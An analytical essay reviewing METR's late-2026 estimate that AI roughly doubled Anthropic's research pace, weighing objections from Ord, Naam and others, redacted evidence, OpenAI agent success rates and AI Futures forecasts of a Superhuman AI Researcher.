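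METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

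METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it was growing no faster than before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. One way to get that figure is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

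Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered without much effort and an individual's speed isn't the company's speed. A 12-fold gain on some tasks is compatible with a much smaller overall gain. If AI made 45 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would be 1.7 times faster.

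### Other readings of the scores

Rodriguez thinks the strongest objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast.

Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year and also gets a single jump of 6 points. In the year of the jump it rises by 16 points and seems to have sped up by 60 per cent, but the next year it rises by 10 again. If the speed-up were lasting, it would rise by 16 points in both years. More data would distinguish a single jump from a lasting speed-up, and METR had a little more data than the public. An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of which finished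 training between July and October.

METR's estimate also depends on the choice of models. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been unusually low, in which case part of its acceleration was catching up. Alternatively, its competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

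In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a contrary analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle this, because AI companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff. Imas and Garicano leave open how much AI contributed.

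All these estimates use tasks that are easy to mark, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR acknowledges that AECI may therefore exaggerate the improvement in broader abilities. The index can also miss real progress. Rodriguez notes that improvement on mathematics benchmarks hasn't sped up much, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems.

### The redacted evidence

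Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about them.

Anthropic withheld some information about bottlenecks, which determine whether the acceleration can continue. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

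Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it would show other companies how to go faster. That could be true, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic from criticism of its methods. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much", and mentions critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

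The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered Ord's objection by pointing out that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the main part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR, but it means that outsiders can't confirm the conclusion or refute it by finding a flaw in the public data.

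### How Anthropic's own account changed

In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the acceleration might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

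The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic had set its warning threshold at two years of progress in one year. By the time it reached that threshold, it planned to have better protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

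In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times faster. A larger speed-up would have to come from help with the other 74 per cent, which fits what staff told METR about assistance.

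The statements from August to November don't all use the same measure, so they conflict less than they seem to. Benzinga (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI. METR's twofold figure compares the current pace with the past pace and includes speedups from every cause. A company could be moving twice as fast as before with only a 1.7-fold contribution from AI, so it could truthfully deny that AI had doubled its speed.

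The models also improved between August and October. By August, Anthropic had become less sure of its assessment, because its best models were scoring too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests to show further gains. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had crossed its threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

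### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People choose the research priorities.

OpenAI published more detailed figures in November, and they are more modest than the word "intern" suggests. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents worked alone on these tasks, whereas somebody directs the intern, so the figures don't contradict the claim about the intern. But an agent that fails on most four-to-eight-hour tasks still needs a lot of supervision.

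Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a project needs all three, faster monitoring won't help much with the other two.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. A team of ten that would give up four people values six people with agents as much as ten without them. This implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls. The companies and models were different, but people may also think harder about what the tools are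 worth when asked about a trade-off.

### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart overstates what agents can do in real research. Using company data, he estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success on internal research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for impossible tasks and broken tools. Projections based on METR's chart are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer than his estimates.

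Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Naam acknowledges that METR uses generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even after correcting for a factor of ten, the projections would still be three or four times too long.

A constant gap wouldn't matter much in the long run, because even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

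OpenAI's published success rates suggest that this depends on the chosen level of reliability. The rates cover only two bands of task length, which is too few to measure a horizon directly, but fitting METR's type of curve to them gives a rough estimate.

| Success rate | Estimated horizon in March | Estimated horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

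At 50 per cent success, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while at 80 per cent it hardly moved. The 80 per cent figures are less certain because they extend the curve well below the two-hour tasks in the data. Still, it is plausible that agents got better at long tasks they used to fail without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

Another complication is that researchers choose which tasks to give agents. Success rates will understate agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as agents get better, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid the kinds of work that agents do badly.

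Naam's figures are a good reason not to assume that agents can already run research projects alone. They are weaker evidence against METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, because an agent that fails often can still save a researcher a great deal of time if its mistakes are quick to spot.

### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, drew a much bolder conclusion from METR's assessment. Its forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

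This is a sharp change from February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. They now say that AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months before the new forecast, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

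| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
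| Run the group's own model, keeping only cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so an error in either would change several of the dates. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI's contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3.

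The forecast from the group's own model also depends on how quickly the speed-up grew. The forecast date moved later when Lifland and colleagues kept only cases in which AI's contribution had been 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. Another method in the post, a simple model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can sustain the loop without more chips. This condition assumes an answer to whether g is larger than f.

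Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would overturn their main conclusions. They also couldn't establish why their earlier model had been so wrong. This is a reason for caution about the corrected version, since a model that failed to predict the acceleration for unknown reasons could also fail to predict a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

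A company can replace its researchers only if AI has research taste at least as good as theirs, meaning the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering on two research questions, but the original authors did not accept the resulting work. If choosing experiments took up a tenth of research time and agents couldn't help with it, research could go at most ten times faster, however quickly agents did everything else. Even a fivefold speed-up would be enormous by historical standards, but it would depend on people continuing to choose the experiments.
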